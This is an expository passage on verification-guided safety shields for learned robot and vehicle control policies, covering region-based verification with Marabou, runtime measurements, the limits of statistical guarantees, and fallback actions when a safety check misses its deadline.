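Suppose a policy measures its distance d from a wall, between 0 and 1 metre, and moves 0.5d + 0.02 metres towards it. The step is too long only if d is below 0.04 metres. A verifier would find a violation in the full range and split the range in half. It would certify the upper half as safe and split the lower half again. After four splits, only distances below 0.0625 metres remain uncertified, so the shield has to run only there. The policy is safe from 0.04 to 0.0625 metres, so checks at those distances are still unnecessary.

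The full method has five steps:

1. A fast program divides the possible inputs into regions and tests random samples from each. It splits regions that contain violations, up to a limit, and provisionally classes the others as safe.
2. A slower program, Marabou, tries to prove that each provisionally safe region contains no violations. If it finds one, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones so that the controller can search them quickly. The merged regions may include some safe inputs.
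4. Another program can turn the list of regions into a logical formula. In the experiments, searching the formula was slightly slower than searching the list, so the researchers left this step out of their timings.
5. While the system runs, the controller calls the shield only if the current input falls in an unsafe region.

Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, far longer than the other steps. The researchers also tested the method on Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way using a laser scanner. The table gives the range over five policies for each task.

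| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps on which the shield still ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Running time with a full shield, relative to the policy alone | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Running time with verification-guided shielding | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

Searching the list of regions also takes time. One navigation policy needed the shield on only 1.3% of steps. Running the shield on every step took 4.5 times as long as running the policy alone, so using it on 1.3% of steps should have taken about 1.05 times as long. It actually took 1.6 times as long, probably mostly because of the search.

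The method lowers the average computing time but not the longest computing time. In an unsafe region, the controller has to search the list and then run the full shield. If the shield is too slow for the control period, it is still too slow in the situations where the policy may fail.

Safety also depends on having found all the unsafe regions. If a program wrongly classes a region as safe, the shield never runs there. Marabou rules this out in Particle World, but the researchers skipped the Marabou check for Mapless Navigation to save time, so those results rely on random samples. The proof also covers only the rules that someone has written down. For example, an obstacle between two laser beams can escape detection. The regions have to be computed again after any retraining.

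Testing alone would have missed the regions. The five Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for every one.

Verifiers can handle only small networks. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) get around this limit by splitting the policy in two. A large model processes images and language and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. The verifier checks only the small network, but it covers every list the large model could produce, so a mistake by the large model cannot invalidate the result.

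This system, called FEARL, had no violations in three simulated environments, and the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. On a real robot, there were no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, while 28% of runs without it had collisions. The success rate was 61% both with and without the shield.

FEARL's guarantee is statistical. In the simulated tests, the target was for at most 0.5% of the certified inputs to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. The 0.5% is a share of all possible inputs, and a robot may encounter some inputs much more often than others. If it encountered some up to 20 times as often as it would if all inputs were equally likely, the bound would allow violations on up to 10% of steps.

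### What to do when time runs out

Control engineers have standard ways to handle a missed deadline. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes stopping the late calculation or letting it run into the next period. Meanwhile, the system can repeat its last command or set the command to zero. Neither command is necessarily safe. If the car on the cliff road has reached its last safe braking point, repeating a command to hold speed would send it over the edge, and so would setting its acceleration to zero.

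A system with a learned policy has further options:

| Action when time runs out | What it requires | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Use the policy's action | Nothing | The guarantee, at the moment the check was needed |
| Use a stored safe action | A plan that an earlier check approved and that is still valid | Progress, and the use of newer information |
| Stop | A state in which stopping is safe | Progress, possibly until someone intervenes |

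SOFAI and PACT use the policy's action when time is short, which is acceptable only if a violation is tolerable. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a system for supervising AI agents. If a check takes too long, the system blocks high-risk actions but may allow lower-risk ones, provided it logs them.

If a safe action is already stored, the safety guarantee holds even when the check finishes late. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), a car always has a verified emergency manoeuvre ready. It adopts a new plan only if that plan also leaves a safe manoeuvre available at the next step, and otherwise carries out the stored one. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer to reach a safe state, so the car has to allow for more possible movements by other road users and will reject more plans.

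A stored plan also expires. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) requires the plan to remain valid for longer than the worst-case time to compute a new one plus one control period. If a planner needs at most 200 milliseconds and the control period is 50 milliseconds, the planner has to start while the stored plan is still valid for more than 250 milliseconds. If the plan is valid for only 50 milliseconds or less, the system switches to its fallback immediately.

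Stopping is the simplest choice, but the system may not start again. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that holds a remotely operated robot's arm still when it finds no acceptable movement. Of 158 holds, 148 lasted at most two control periods, or 40 milliseconds, but one lasted 61 seconds. Because the arm did not move, the filter rejected the same position 3,069 times until the operator stepped in. The filter's calculations took only about 0.5 milliseconds, so a faster computer would not have helped.

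A check can also produce a usable answer before it finishes. Gruber and Althoff first verify a car's plan with a rough model that overestimates where other road users could go, then refine the model if time remains. Suppose a cyclist could be anywhere within 10 metres under the rough model, but only within 4 metres under the refined one. If time runs out after the rough check, the car may brake for a cyclist it could have passed safely, but it will not accept a plan that the refined check would have rejected.
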